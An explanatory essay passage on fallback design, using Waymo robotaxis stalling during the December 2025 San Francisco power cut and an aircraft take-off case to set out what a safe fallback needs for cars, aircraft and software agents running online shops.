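Stopping can be a dangerous fallback for a car when many cars do it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waiting cars added to the congestion. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

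Waiting for confirmation makes sense when one car is unsure about one junction, but the number of cars asking caused trouble. As a made-up example, suppose 40 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 120 the backlog grows by 40 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. Cars that block a street while they wait may cause other cars to ask for help.

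Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology and law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Remote staff may then need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

As the power cut continued, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. A car parked at the kerb is safer than one stopped at a junction, but it needs to find a space first. Waymo also began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In the example, halving the requests from 120 to 60 a minute would prevent the backlog, but a person would have fewer chances to catch a car's mistake.

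Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage, since it could damage roads and cut the phone network the cars use to reach remote staff.

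An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it moving, for example by circling. It can't circle forever, because it is burning fuel, but many aircraft can circle at once because air traffic controllers assign them different heights and places to wait. On the runway at Brisbane, the right fallback for the same fault changed in less than a minute. When warning flags replaced the airspeed readings at 50 knots, the crew could still have stopped. They didn't respond until the aircraft was too fast to stop safely, and from then on continuing the take-off was the safer choice.

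### What a good fallback requires

A good fallback needs a safe state that the agent can still reach, a trigger that works in unfamiliar situations, and enough capacity for every agent that may use it at the same time. These requirements also apply to software, such as when an agent that looks after an online shop can fall back to the previous day's version of the payment software.

The agent can reach that state only if the old version still works. If it has already converted the customer records to a format that the old version can't read, going back could make the failure worse. Before making such a change, the agent should therefore test that it can go back, and keep a copy of the records in the old format.

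An agent that is confident in a wrong diagnosis may never start the fallback. A separate program could start it whenever most payments have failed for five minutes, regardless of the agent's diagnosis. That program should measure completed payments directly, because the agent's reports could repeat its mistake.

The capacity of a fallback is easy to overlook because designers usually test one agent at a time. If 1,000 shops use the same agent and their payment company fails, all of them may switch to the same backup company within a minute and overload it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex for groups, in which each agent has its own safeguard and the safety of the whole depends on how the safeguards interact. For the shops, the design would have to account for the backup company's limit, perhaps by reserving capacity or switching the shops over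 in batches. Engineers would then need to rehearse the fallback with all 1,000 shops losing their payment company at once.
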